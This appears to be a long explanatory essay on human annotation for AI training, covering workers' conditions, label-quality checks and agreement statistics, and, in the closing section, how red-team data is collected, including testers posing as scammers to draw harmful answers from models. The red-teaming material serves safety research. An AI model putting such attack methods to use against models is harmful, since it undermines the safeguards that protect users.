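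For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), researchers at Google, spoke with people at both ends of such chains. They interviewed 25 annotators in India, ten people who managed annotation projects in several countries, and 12 practitioners, mostly in the United States, whose work depended on labeled data. Most of the annotators labeled images for self-driving cars. The researchers held the interviews by video during the pandemic, so they couldn't watch anyone work.

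One annotator labeled the grass beside roads. The client rejected the work because it didn't separate dry grass from gravel, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. The annotator pointed out that the two could be hard to tell apart, and that the distinction didn't matter where a fence would keep the car away from both, but others dismissed this as laziness.

The annotator may have been wrong. The client may have needed the distinction for some other reason, such as deciding where a car could safely pull over. But the annotator never learned of one, and the client may not have found out that some of the pictures were nearly impossible to label correctly.

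Someone who gets this response will probably hesitate to report the next bad rule. Wang and colleagues didn't test this, but only one of the 25 annotators described a suggestion that a client had adopted, and it was for a magnifying-glass icon in the labeling software.

The practitioners knew little about who the annotators were, how they had learned the task or how they did it, and could not contact them directly. Two of the 12 thought contact was unnecessary, but more believed knowing about the annotation process would improve the data. *The Problems with Proxies* (2024) points out that annotators are well placed to notice problems such as a dataset representing some groups badly, but that the people who commission the work have discouraged them from giving their views.

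### Near-perfect accuracy and hourly counts

At the companies in Wang and colleagues' study, a quality analyst checked every file, a senior analyst checked a sample and a project manager did a final check. By then, accuracy was usually around 98%, and some annotators said their companies demanded no errors. Accuracy meant following the client's requirements, so an annotator could score 100% while applying a rule that was useless for a self-driving car.

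Annotators also had quantity targets, which companies commonly raised as soon as most people could meet them. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 40, then 50 and finally 65. The target could be the same for drawing boxes around objects as for labeling every part of an image, which takes much longer. When a project was short of time, some companies skipped training, and newcomers learned by sitting next to someone already doing the work.

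*Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes how companies set such targets. One of the researchers spent 160 hours at two annotation centers in India in 2022, watching people match products for online shops, check road signs for maps and correct bills from cashierless stores. The team also drew on conversations with 30 annotators, eight team leaders and seven managers.

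Before starting a new kind of task, annotators tried a sample to find a reasonable pace, which the client had to approve. On one mapping project, they arrived at 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70, which would cut the time for each task from 72 seconds to between about 51 and 60. A senior manager said clients didn't acknowledge how hard it is to keep up one hour's pace all day. People who have to work this fast may skim, but the researchers didn't compare labels from faster and slower work.

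Pressure also came from the center itself. The cashierless-store client hadn't asked for quality analysts, but the center checked every task at its own expense and reported 99.5% accuracy, hoping to sell the client a quality-control team.

Accuracy scores also affected which tasks people were willing to do. An annotator named Teju had to decide whether two product listings matched, but she couldn't tell whether one of them was for a film or a video game, and her colleagues weren't sure either. One advised her to skip the task, because managers would call a meeting and lecture them if their accuracy dropped.

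A hypothetical example shows why skipping ambiguous tasks was tempting. Suppose an annotator receives 250 tasks in a day, 230 clear and 20 ambiguous. If she labels all the clear ones and half of the ambiguous ones correctly, her accuracy is 240/250, or 96%. If she skips the ambiguous ones and they don't count, her accuracy is 100%. Her manager sees an improvement, but the client gets a dataset without the 20 cases that might have shown where its categories were unclear.

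In preference data, many ambiguous tasks would be comparisons between answers of similar quality. Researchers sometimes discard these on purpose, as Anthropic did in its early work. If annotators skip them without explanation, researchers may wrongly assume the remaining pairs are typical of the model's answers.

Of these three studies, *Making Data Work Count* comes closest to showing an effect on the data. The researchers saw the pressure to skip hard tasks but didn't measure how many were missing from the data or train a model without them.

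The centers also gave annotators a "goodwill" score, based partly on how compliant they were. An annotator who thought a rule was wrong might reasonably worry that complaining would lower that score.

### US workers who rate search results and chatbots

In September 2025, the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a study of US data workers. They surveyed 160 people and interviewed 15 of them. Participants included people who rated search results or evaluated language models, as well as content moderators and others.

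A union that campaigns for these workers co-wrote the report, and participants were recruited through social media and worker networks. People with complaints were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is better evidence that certain problems exist than of how common they are.

In the survey, 87% said they were regularly given tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Among those whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half said the time was often too short to do the work accurately. Some people who rated AI answers were frustrated that they couldn't give feedback detailed enough to improve the tool.

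Their median pay was $15 an hour. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who has waited for hours has a good reason to accept any task that appears, including one they don't understand.

The chain of companies can be longer than in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Some people who work on Google projects are employees of the vendor GlobalLogic, while others work for one of at least seven staffing firms that supply GlobalLogic with workers. A rater who is confused by the guidelines may have to work out which company to ask.

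AWU-CWA and TechEquity conclude that workers' lack of control leads to riskier AI systems. This is plausible, especially for the poorly trained raters, but it is based on what workers said about their jobs. The survey didn't compare their ratings with those of people who had more training or more time.

### Experts who write rubrics for Mercor

Better pay doesn't necessarily solve these problems. Mercor, founded in 2023, recruits lawyers, bankers, screenwriters and other professionals to produce training data, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both been customers. According to Fortune (2026), Mercor claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour, and the rates in its job postings range from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts.

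凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) is a Chinese translation of *You Could Be Next*, Josh Dzieza's article for The Verge and New York Magazine. Dzieza interviewed more than 30 people who produce AI training data, most of whom used false names because they feared retaliation. One of them, Katya, joined several hundred people on a Mercor project. They wrote questions a user might ask a chatbot, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of what made those answers ideal. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. Managers called the customer "the client," and workers who discovered its name couldn't tell even their colleagues.

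This ignorance may matter more for rubrics than for pictures of cars. Suppose a lawyer has to write criteria for an answer about a landlord who won't return a deposit. If the model is for the public, the rubric should probably reward plain language and a clear next step. If it's for law firms, the rubric should give more points for citing the right statute. A lawyer who doesn't know who the model is for has to guess. Dzieza doesn't report a rubric that went wrong this way, but a client could easily reduce the risk by describing the intended users without naming itself.

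Almost every worker Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the requirements grew, the time limits shrank and the pay fell. Katya's third project was much like her first, except that she also had to write questions the model couldn't answer. She had the same amount of time for each task and earned $8 less an hour.

A retail expert on a similar project saw the time limit for each task fall from eight hours to five, then to three and a half. She turned off the software that monitored her computer and asked chatbots how to turn her questions into ones the chatbots couldn't answer. Then she asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human.

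The worker describes how time pressure changed the data itself, which is stronger evidence than a general complaint about deadlines, though it is only one person's account. Developers often use model-generated data on purpose, but this client was paying for a retail expert's knowledge. Questions that a chatbot invents may be difficult for artificial reasons and miss the problems that come up in real shops.

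Other people have apparently done something similar, and Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that multiple OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for it. Firing people may discourage others, but it doesn't give honest experts enough time to do the task.

Chris, a former television writer, had noticed that people who mentioned on Slack that a hard task had run over were sometimes gone the next day. He hid the extra time he needed by turning off the monitoring software while he read instructions, and again if he went over the time limit, and working without pay. His managers would have seen shorter times than the tasks really took, and might have concluded that the limit was generous.

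Not knowing how they are evaluated can also discourage workers from being careful. An excerpt of Dzieza's article in Longreads refers to each platform's "unique and mysterious recipe of productivity metrics." If experts don't know how a company measures their productivity, they can't tell whether spending another 20 minutes on a rubric will help them or lose them the job.

The hours are unpredictable too. In a passage that Almost Social (2026) quotes from the article, one worker asks how long a batch of tasks will last, and another asks "whether I can sleep or not." The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That is about $133 each, or roughly an hour and a half of work at the average rate of $86 an hour. Many must therefore have little or no paid work on a typical day, so a high hourly rate doesn't guarantee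 a steady income. Tired people competing for the next task seem likely to make more mistakes, but none of these accounts measures that.

The Mercor accounts support the earlier findings about time pressure and workers who don't know what their data is for. They fit less well with Miceli and colleagues' picture of annotators applying a client's categories, because rubric writers supply many of the criteria themselves. The writers don't have the final say, though, because other workers then grade their rubrics. The zero-error demand that some of the Indian annotators described would also be hard to apply to rubrics, since there is often no agreed correct version.

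### Why developers use outside companies

Developers have good reasons to buy annotation from outside companies. All 12 practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study put data quality and cost first, and some thought annotation companies balanced the two better than crowdsourcing sites. The companies also recruited and trained annotators, checked their work and managed the project. One practitioner explained that the engineers' job was to build machine learning systems, not to manage crowds of workers.

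Outside companies can also find experts a developer needs too briefly to hire permanently, such as 50 cardiologists for three weeks. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, Mercor's co-founder discusses why AI companies need rubrics more than raw text and why Mercor pays poets $150 an hour. Foody has an obvious interest in saying so, but someone who has spent years judging poems will probably write better criteria than an engineer.

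Some workers also benefit. The Indian annotators had salaries and benefits that people on crowdsourcing sites usually lack, and many were proud of contributing to AI. In the US survey, people valued working from home at flexible hours, especially if they had a disability or cared for relatives. Mercor contractors described the pay as excellent in Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

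Companies also have reasons for secrecy, since a rubric can reveal what they plan to build and some annotators see private information. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside 'Project Lily'* that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models, and that the prompts can include sensitive personal details. Those readers should have to keep what they see confidential. But an annotator can protect a user's medical history and still know what the ratings are for, and can question a guideline without making it public.

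### Letting annotators question a rule

The simplest way to shorten the chain is to let annotators send questions directly to the people who wrote the guidelines, but this is expensive at scale. If 30,000 contractors each asked one question a week and every answer took five minutes, answering them would take 2,500 hours a week, or about 60 full-time jobs. Many people would ask the same things, though, so the vendor could group the questions and send the guideline writers the most common ones, along with a random sample in the annotators' own words. The writers could then post their answers where everyone on the project would see them.

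If the developer wants independent opinions, the authors should explain what a rule means without telling annotators which of two replies to pick.

One practitioner in Wang and colleagues' study worked for a company that told annotators how their data had improved its model. Annotators who know how their labels affected the model may be better able to spot a guideline that isn't working.

Paid training would help with some of the problems that the US workers and Chris described. The pay should cover the time people spend reading instructions, both at the start of a project and whenever the guidelines change. A company could start the task timer only after people finish reading, so that careful readers don't look slow and the company gets a more accurate measure of how long the tasks take.

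Annotators also need a way to contest a rule without hurting their scores. When Teju couldn't classify the film or game, she could have marked the task as unresolved by the guidelines, and the company could have left it out of her accuracy score until the client replied. Some people would use this option to avoid difficult tasks, but reviewers could check a sample of the objections. The client would then at least have the ambiguous cases instead of a gap in the data.

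An option for annotators to object would matter most for rules that are clear but wrong, like the ones Meta withdrew on romantic conversations with children. But someone with the authority to change the rule would have to read the objection.

Miceli and colleagues recommend recording whose reasoning shaped the categories, who resolved disagreements and who decided whether labels were correct. They want clients to help keep this record, since annotation begins with the client's instructions. An engineer who later finds a strange pattern in the labels could then use the record to learn whether it came from the client's rule or from a team leader's answer to a question.

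Individual workers may still be afraid to speak up if a company can drop them overnight. AWU-CWA and TechEquity therefore want workers to be able to organize and bargain without fear of breaking a confidentiality agreement. *Invisible Workers Visible Harms* (2026), a report on data work in Asia and Africa from GIZ, Germany's international development agency, also recommends ways for workers to raise concerns collectively. A union or elected representative could report, without naming anyone, that a guideline was confusing hundreds of people.

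None of these studies tested whether such changes produce better labels. A developer could test this at modest cost by giving a random half of the annotators on a project paid reading time and a way to contact the guideline writers directly. Both groups would label the same items, including some deliberately ambiguous ones, and the guideline writers would judge the labels without knowing which group produced them.

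## Checking whether the labels can be trusted

When a batch of labels comes back, someone has to decide whether to use it. They usually can't compare every label with the right answer, because companies pay for labels to get answers they don't already have. The remaining checks are indirect, and each can miss serious mistakes.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) reviews 132 publications on annotation quality and reports interviews with ten researchers in North America about their annotation projects. All ten had worked as annotators and nine had managed annotation, mostly in law and education. Eight read through some of the labels to see whether they looked right. Seven calculated how often annotators agreed, and four compared labels with answers they already trusted. Very few had asked the same person to label the same item twice, and one interviewee didn't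 know of that ever being done.

### What the usual checks miss

Items with known answers, like the ones Scale AI mixed into OpenAI's summarization work, catch annotators who click at random. But these items need obvious answers, so an annotator can pass by spotting terrible replies and still guess when both replies are decent. Some of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that these items will keep missing problems if they don't resemble the rest of the data.

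The known answers used to check annotators may also be less certain than they look. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers had planned to use 12 items for quality control because earlier annotators had all agreed on them. The new annotators gave those items varied labels, so removing everyone who missed the expected answer might have excluded people whose reading was reasonable.

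Giving an annotator the same item again later shows whether their judgment is stable. *Consistency is Key* (2023), cited by Harvey and colleagues, found that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers on language technology reported this check. It exposes guessing, but it doesn't catch an annotator who applies the wrong rule every time.

Even a careful person can label the same material inconsistently. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, Shvets (2026) had one expert divide three Sumerian myths into passages and label each passage's role in the story, such as "negotiation" or "return." The expert did this three times, from five weeks to ten months apart. The passages began in much the same places each time, but many labels changed. Agreement between the labels, corrected for chance, was only 0.17 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect. The expert had invented the labels, so unfamiliarity can't explain the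 changes. The study is thin evidence about chatbot ratings, since it covers only one person labeling ancient myths.

When researchers read the labels themselves, they can notice problems that nobody thought to measure, as OpenAI's researchers did with the copied summaries. But if 1% of labels have a serious fault, a researcher who reads 100 of them has about a 37% chance of seeing none. Harvey and colleagues found that these reviews were informal and that people rarely wrote down the results, so the next team to use the data couldn't learn from them.

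The last check is to train a model on the data and see whether it improves. In the six-week vendor contracts that Lambert describes, the buyer hopes to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week. If the model doesn't improve, the labels may be bad, or the team may be too new to RLHF to use them well. If it does improve, the developer still has to ask who judged the improvement, because a reward model that has learned its annotators' shared mistake will predict new labels from the same annotators very well.

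### What an agreement score measures

Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two annotators, corrects for chance in the same way as the adjusted figures for OpenAI's summaries, but its chance rate is calculated from how often each annotator uses each label. Two annotators who each pick answer A over answer B half the time would agree by chance on $0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.5$, or 50%, of the items. If they actually agree on 73%, about the rate among InstructGPT's annotators, kappa is $(0.73 - 0.50)/0.50 = 0.46$.

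Kappa depends heavily on how balanced the labels are. If two annotators each call 10% of answers harmful, they would agree by chance 82% of the time. If they actually agree on 90% of answers, kappa is only 0.44, slightly lower than for 73% agreement in the balanced example.

In the balanced case, annotators would produce a kappa of 0.46 if each picked the better answer about 84% of the time and made mistakes independently. They would produce the same kappa if each independently picked the worse answer about 84% of the time, because kappa measures only how much people agree. There is also no settled threshold for a good score, and Harvey and colleagues cite a review that found 22 published measures of agreement.

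Trying to raise the agreement score can make the data worse. One of their interviewees had labeled gender stereotypes in trial transcripts. Speakers kept interrupting one another, which made individual sentences hard to label, so the team switched to longer passages and expected agreement to increase. But a stereotype that came up three times in a passage then counted only once, even though the interviewee thought the repetition would affect listeners.

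A low agreement score can also have several causes. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in the round when a new annotator joined. The newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of the items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. Given that gap, the newcomer could have agreed with either colleague on at most about 63% of items. The newcomer may have misread the guidelines, or the other two may have grown used to overlooking stigma. The researchers couldn't tell which from the score, so they discussed the disagreements and revised the guidelines.

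### Random mistakes and shared mistakes

Suppose annotators prefer an accurate answer to an inaccurate one 90% of the time, but a software fault flips 20% of their labels at random. The accurate answer then wins

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.74$$

of the recorded comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap between the two answers' scores is the logarithm of the odds of winning. It shrinks from $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, about 2.20, to $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, about 1.05. The reward model becomes less confident but still learns that the accurate answer is better.

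Even random labeling mistakes do some damage, because they weaken strong preferences the most. With 20% of labels flipped, no answer can appear to win more than 80% of the time. If 99% of people would reject an answer that recommends a fatal dose, the data will show about 79% rejecting it. A 90% preference will show up as 74%, so the nearly unanimous preference now looks only a little stronger.

Now suppose that nothing flips the labels, but 60% of the annotators are in a hurry. Careful annotators choose the accurate answer 80% of the time. Hurried ones usually choose the inaccurate answer because it is more polished, and pick the accurate one only 20% of the time. The accurate answer wins

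$$0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.44$$

of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to prefer the inaccurate one. More labels won't help. With 100 comparisons, 44% could easily be a chance departure from an even split. With 10,000 it couldn't, and the model would learn the wrong lesson more reliably.

A manager who removes the annotators who agree least with their colleagues would make the labels less accurate. If every choice is independent, a careful annotator in this group agrees with a randomly chosen colleague about 46% of the time, and a hurried one about 54%, so the manager would remove the careful annotators. Agreement among those left would rise from 51% to 68%, which looks like success, but the accurate answer would win 20% of the time instead of 44%.

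Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that something similar could happen when annotators work under stress. Even if annotators didn't influence each other, their choices might all shift in the same direction, and averaging wouldn't remove the shift. They propose a way to test this hypothesis but have no data showing that it has happened. They also point out that feedback datasets usually lack records of annotators' workload, breaks or time on task, so outsiders would struggle to test the hypothesis.

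### Anthropic's early approach

Anthropic selected annotators for its early work by their conversations with the AI rather than by agreement, and the resulting labels probably contained both kinds of mistake. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, guessed that good writers would also be good judges of answers, and found writing easier to spot-check than labels. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the data.

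Bai and colleagues later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples. The two groups agreed only about 63% of the time, which the researchers called poor. OpenAI researchers had reached 77% agreement with their workers on a different task, summarization. Yet the largest reward model trained on the workers' choices agreed with Bai and colleagues slightly more often than the workers themselves did. This makes sense if much of the disagreement was random, because a model that learns from thousands of choices can average out individual mistakes. The researchers suspected that the 320 examples were unrepresentative, so these results are weak evidence.

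Mistakes that many workers shared did not average out in the same way. The researchers told workers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to do much fact-checking, and the workers often preferred answers containing web addresses that didn't work. Spot-checks of the workers' writing wouldn't catch this, since someone who writes well may still not check links.

The reward model scored 86% on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, compared with a reported human average of 75%. But in the three mistakes it made most confidently, it preferred a thorough, well-written answer with misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, someone asked how US presidential elections work. The reward model strongly preferred a detailed explanation of the Electoral College, which wrongly said there are 270 electors instead of 538, to a reply that admitted not knowing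 and suggested Google.

The example was unusually hard because Anthropic's researchers had written that reply themselves, and the reward model had been trained only on text from AI models. The reply may also have looked good to workers who weren't checking facts. Someone who saw only the 86% figure would not know that the most confident mistakes had anything in common.

### A preference too small to notice

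A bias can be so slight in each person's choices that the choices look like guesses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, investigated why chatbots overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate." They had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 model, one trained on human feedback and one not, continue nearly 10,000 scientific abstracts. The version trained on human feedback used "nuanced" more than 80 times as often as the other.

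The researchers then made 30 pairs of abstracts with similar length and content. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words the trained model favors, and the other contained few. They recruited 400 people in countries where AI companies often hire annotators, mostly in Africa, and asked them which abstracts they preferred. Each person also saw two trap items with an instruction in the middle of the text to click the left button. The researchers excluded 158 people who failed at least one trap, 18 who answered too fast and 11 who finished too few items.

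In the 4,039 ratings that remained, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but they tested it as if every rating were independent, when one person could give 20. Their second analysis allows for differences between people and between texts. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point lead over an even split could be due to chance. When the wordier abstract included "nuanced," the word whose use had grown the most, people chose it only 46.6% of the time. They may have recognized the word as typical of AI. The experiment makes the link between annotators' taste and chatbots' vocabulary plausible but doesn't establish it, and the researchers didn't train a model on the ratings.

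If the preference for wordier abstracts is real, an agreement score wouldn't reveal it. Two people who each choose the wordier abstract 52.4% of the time would agree on 50.1% of pairs, about the same as if they chose at random. A reward model with enough data could still learn the preference, and reinforcement learning could exaggerate it. Trap items wouldn't reveal it either, because the people in the final sample had passed them. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality, but age or dialect could also explain the choice.

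### Ratings that change from one day to the next

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question whether annotators always have a preference to report. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, two public datasets in which people score AI responses or the harmfulness of prompts on a scale of about 100 points. When one person had rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms.

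One PRISM annotator saw the same exchange three times and rated it 10, 50 and 100. In the exchange, a user says hello and the model offers to help. In PluriHarms, one person gave a score of 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing.

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted 44 inconsistent ratings of identical exchanges by probable cause, which they inferred from the text and the scores. In 25 cases, like the greeting, they thought the annotator had nothing to form a stable opinion about. In another 14, a person could reasonably have judged the answer by different standards on different days. For example, one annotator gave scores of 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced at first and evasive later. Four cases looked like inattention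 or confusion, and one looked like a real opinion that hadn't settled.

In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated harm about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. (The abstract describes the 13 points as the effect of removing the less consistent half, but that would normally move the average by only about half the gap.) Removing the less consistent half changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A company that pooled all the ratings could therefore end up with a more permissive model than one that excluded the less consistent annotators.

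Consistent annotators may still be wrong. Someone who scores almost every prompt near 100 will be very consistent and have a high average, so the scale itself may produce part of the link between consistency and high scores. The PluriHarms comparison also relied on only seven pairs of similar prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is unknown whether filtering would improve a reward model. They found that annotators' demographic and psychological traits explained little or none of the inconsistency, so a company probably couldn't avoid the problem by hiring a different kind of person.

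### When disagreement is not a mistake

Annotators may disagree because they value different things, but the usual checks treat disagreement as a fault. Suppose someone with advanced cancer asks a chatbot about their chances. One annotator prefers the reply that starts with the survival rate, and another prefers the one that asks how much the person wants to know. Both have read the replies carefully, and each would make the same choice again next week. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that developers should keep such differences in the data. Harvey and colleagues note that agreement isn't necessarily a meaningful measure when the task is to state a preference.

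This is a good objection to removing every annotator who disagrees with the majority, but it doesn't make every unusual label valuable. If a third annotator misread the survival rate, a doctor could identify that label as a mistake. A doctor's training can't settle which of the first two annotators is right, though. Under Coyne's three models, whether their disagreement counts as error depends on what the annotators are there for.

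Disagreement can also come from how the company asks for labels. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) had 33 computer science students label 720 items from Anthropic's dataset in two formats. In one, students rated each response from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw two responses and said which was better, if either, and by how much. Two students labeled each item, and the same students used both formats at different times. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

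| Measure | Rating each response | Comparing two responses |
|---|---|---|
| Same preference from both students | 54% | 59% |
| Kappa for the preference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Share of labels with large disagreements | 9.8% | 13% |

Agreement was about equally good in both formats, but the items with large disagreements were mostly different. The overlap between the two sets of items was only 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. A student's ratings implied the same preference as their direct comparison only 60% of the time.

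Removing the items with large disagreements raised kappa for the size of the preference from 0.43 to 0.72 in the comparison format. Some rise was guaranteed, because the filter removes the items that lower the score. A manager might mistake the removed items for confusing ones, though many would not have caused large disagreements in the other format. Language models that labeled the same data tended to agree with one another more than the students did, but matched the students' preferences only moderately. High agreement among AI raters is therefore weak evidence that they judge as people would.

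Harvey and colleagues list five sources of bad labels, each of which calls for a different response:

- Error: the annotator didn't follow the instructions. More training or feedback may help, and the company may have to remove some people.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the case, so someone should rewrite them.
- Impossibility: the item lacks necessary information, as when annotators have to judge a summary without seeing the original. The company should repair the item or drop it.
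- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values or assumptions. Harvey and colleagues suggest clearer instructions or categories.
- Identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as a chatbot when the company wanted human opinions. The company should remove those labels.

Clearer instructions can make people with different values give the same label, but someone must still choose whose values the instructions reflect. Harvey and colleagues also cite a study in which managers treated nearly all low agreement as error and refused to pay large numbers of annotators. If the instructions were ambiguous, this punished annotators for the managers' mistake without fixing the instructions.

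### Who can tell error from a difference in values

Suppose answer A really is more accurate than answer B, and a company collects many independent judgments of pairs like this one. Three quite different situations produce the same agreement score:

| What is happening | Two annotators agree | An annotator repeats their own choice | A wins | Best possible accuracy in predicting new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
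| Everyone prefers A but picks B by accident 20% of the time | 68% | 68% | 80% | 80% |
| 80% of annotators always prefer A, and 20% always prefer B because they value its gentler tone | 68% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Everyone is hurried and picks B, the more polished answer, 80% of the time | 68% | 68% | 20% | 80% |

The 68% alone doesn't distinguish these situations, and neither does a reward model's accuracy at predicting new labels from the same annotators. An independent test with trustworthy answers could expose the hurried annotators if it covered the right kind of question, but it wouldn't show whether the labels or the training code had caused the failure. OpenAI's reversed reward would have failed such a test even with perfect labels. No test of the model's accuracy can distinguish the first two situations, because A wins equally often in both.

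Showing annotators the same item twice can help separate accidental disagreements from stable differences between them. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement on similarity of meaning was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, a measure related to kappa that works with rating scales and more than two annotators. But when annotators saw a pair again much later, with the responses in reverse order, their second rating was never more than one point from their first. A one-point margin is lenient on a five-point scale, but the result suggests that the annotators had different ideas of similarity and were not just guessing.

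Annotators who consistently disagree may still come to agree later. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), annotators scored how subjective texts were, and their first scores had almost nothing in common. When two of them rescored 250 texts, the correlation between their scores was 0.68, higher than either annotator's correlation with their own earlier scores. They seem to have moved toward a common standard. However, the first scores for some of these texts had differed by more than 50 points, and gaps that large tend to shrink on rescoring anyway.

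Asking annotators the same question again can't show why their answers stay the same. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of annotators who take "helpful" to mean informative, supportive or practical. Each could answer consistently while applying a different standard. Annotators can also choose the same label but understand the text differently. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) found this in about 13% of its data.

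The most direct way to check a label is to ask the annotator to explain it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had annotators explain their labels and then judge whether each explanation made sense. A label with no valid reason counts as an error, while different labels with good reasons count as real variation. For answers about cancer, the reviewers should include someone who knows medicine. In *Label from Somewhere*, Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to reflect on how their own position shaped their judgments. This revealed things that a list of demographic traits would miss, but it could also leave people emotionally exposed, so a company shouldn't require it for every label.

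Asking annotators to explain their choices is practical on a sample. If two annotators each spend five minutes per item on 200 disputed items, that takes about 33 hours. The person who reads the explanations also needs each annotator's separate labels, the time they took and the version of the guidelines they followed. A vendor often has these records but doesn't know what the reward model learned from the labels. The developer's researchers can see what it learned, but if the vendor delivers only the winning answers, they may find that the model scores polished mistakes highly and be unable to trace this to hurried annotators.

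## Collecting red-team data and putting it to use

Red-teamers try to get bad answers from a model, while preference annotators mostly judge whatever answers it gives. A red-teamer might pose as a scammer, or as someone with an eating disorder who wants diet advice.

Red-teamers try to make a model fail, so their success rate isn't an estimate of how often it fails in ordinary use. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025) make this point in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, after interviewing 26 people and observing three public testing events. Red-team data can also miss failures that appear only when people use a model for their daily work.

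One record of an attack can serve several purposes. Suppose a tester persuades a model to write a believable news story about a bank collapse that never happened. The developer could pair the story with a refusal and train the model to prefer the refusal. It could instead keep the request secret and use it to test later versions, since training on the record would spoil it as a test. An executive with the authority to delay a release could also decide that the failure is serious enough to do so.

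This table gives one workable way to divide the job. It doesn't describe any particular company.

| Step | Possible owner | What can go wrong without one |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the harms | A safety policy lead, with experts on each harm | Testers use whatever list came with an old dataset |
| Recruit testers | A red-team manager | Everyone knows the same tricks |
| Judge success | Reviewers who neither wrote the attack nor trained the model | Each report counts something different |
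| Store and label records | A data manager | Nobody can repeat the attack |
| Pass records to training | The keeper of the test set, at the training team's request | Test items end up in the training data |
| Confirm the fix | The red team | Engineers close the case while the weakness remains |

### Choosing the harms and the testers

A team that reuses an old dataset also adopts its creators' ideas of harm. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 22 people who had built or reused red-team datasets. Those who reused them rarely questioned the datasets' categories. One interviewee chose mostly requests for illegal advice, because these seemed more important and more straightforward than fake news about celebrities. Another, building a dataset about stigma, kept only the stigmas that seemed reasonable to the team and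 to people living in the US.

These were sensible ways to finish a research project, but a developer that tests its model on such a dataset lets outside researchers choose its priorities. None of the 22 had worked with experts from outside computer science specifically on red teaming. Only three worked in industry, though, so large developers may do better.

Singh and colleagues' interviewees wanted testers with knowledge of AI models, of fields such as medicine, and of what particular communities find harmful. They disagreed about the right mix of testers. One complained that companies hired people "off the street" with no training in testing, while others thought ordinary people were more likely to use a model the way its users do. A doctor may recognize a dangerous answer but not know how to get past a refusal, and a security specialist may have the opposite problem, so it probably makes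 sense to have them work together.

### Anthropic's 38,961 attacks

Anthropic ran the best-documented early project by a developer. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 US crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get harmful answers from models of various sizes. Anthropic told them to "make the AI behave badly" but let them decide what was harmful. At each turn, a worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which produced preference data as a by-product. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). Workers considered about 35% of their attacks successful.

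Three other people then reviewed each of 1,000 attacks, half of which targeted a model trained with RLHF. Agreement among the attacker and the three reviewers was only 0.32 on Fleiss's kappa, a measure like Cohen's kappa that works with more than two raters. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to success (3 or 4) or failure, and to 0.55 when they also left out the attacker. The attackers may have judged success differently from people who had not taken part in the conversation, which is a reason to use separate reviewers.

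The reviewers couldn't settle every case either. Some attacks asked for instructions that only a chemist or weapons expert could evaluate, and the researchers didn't know whether their workers had that expertise.

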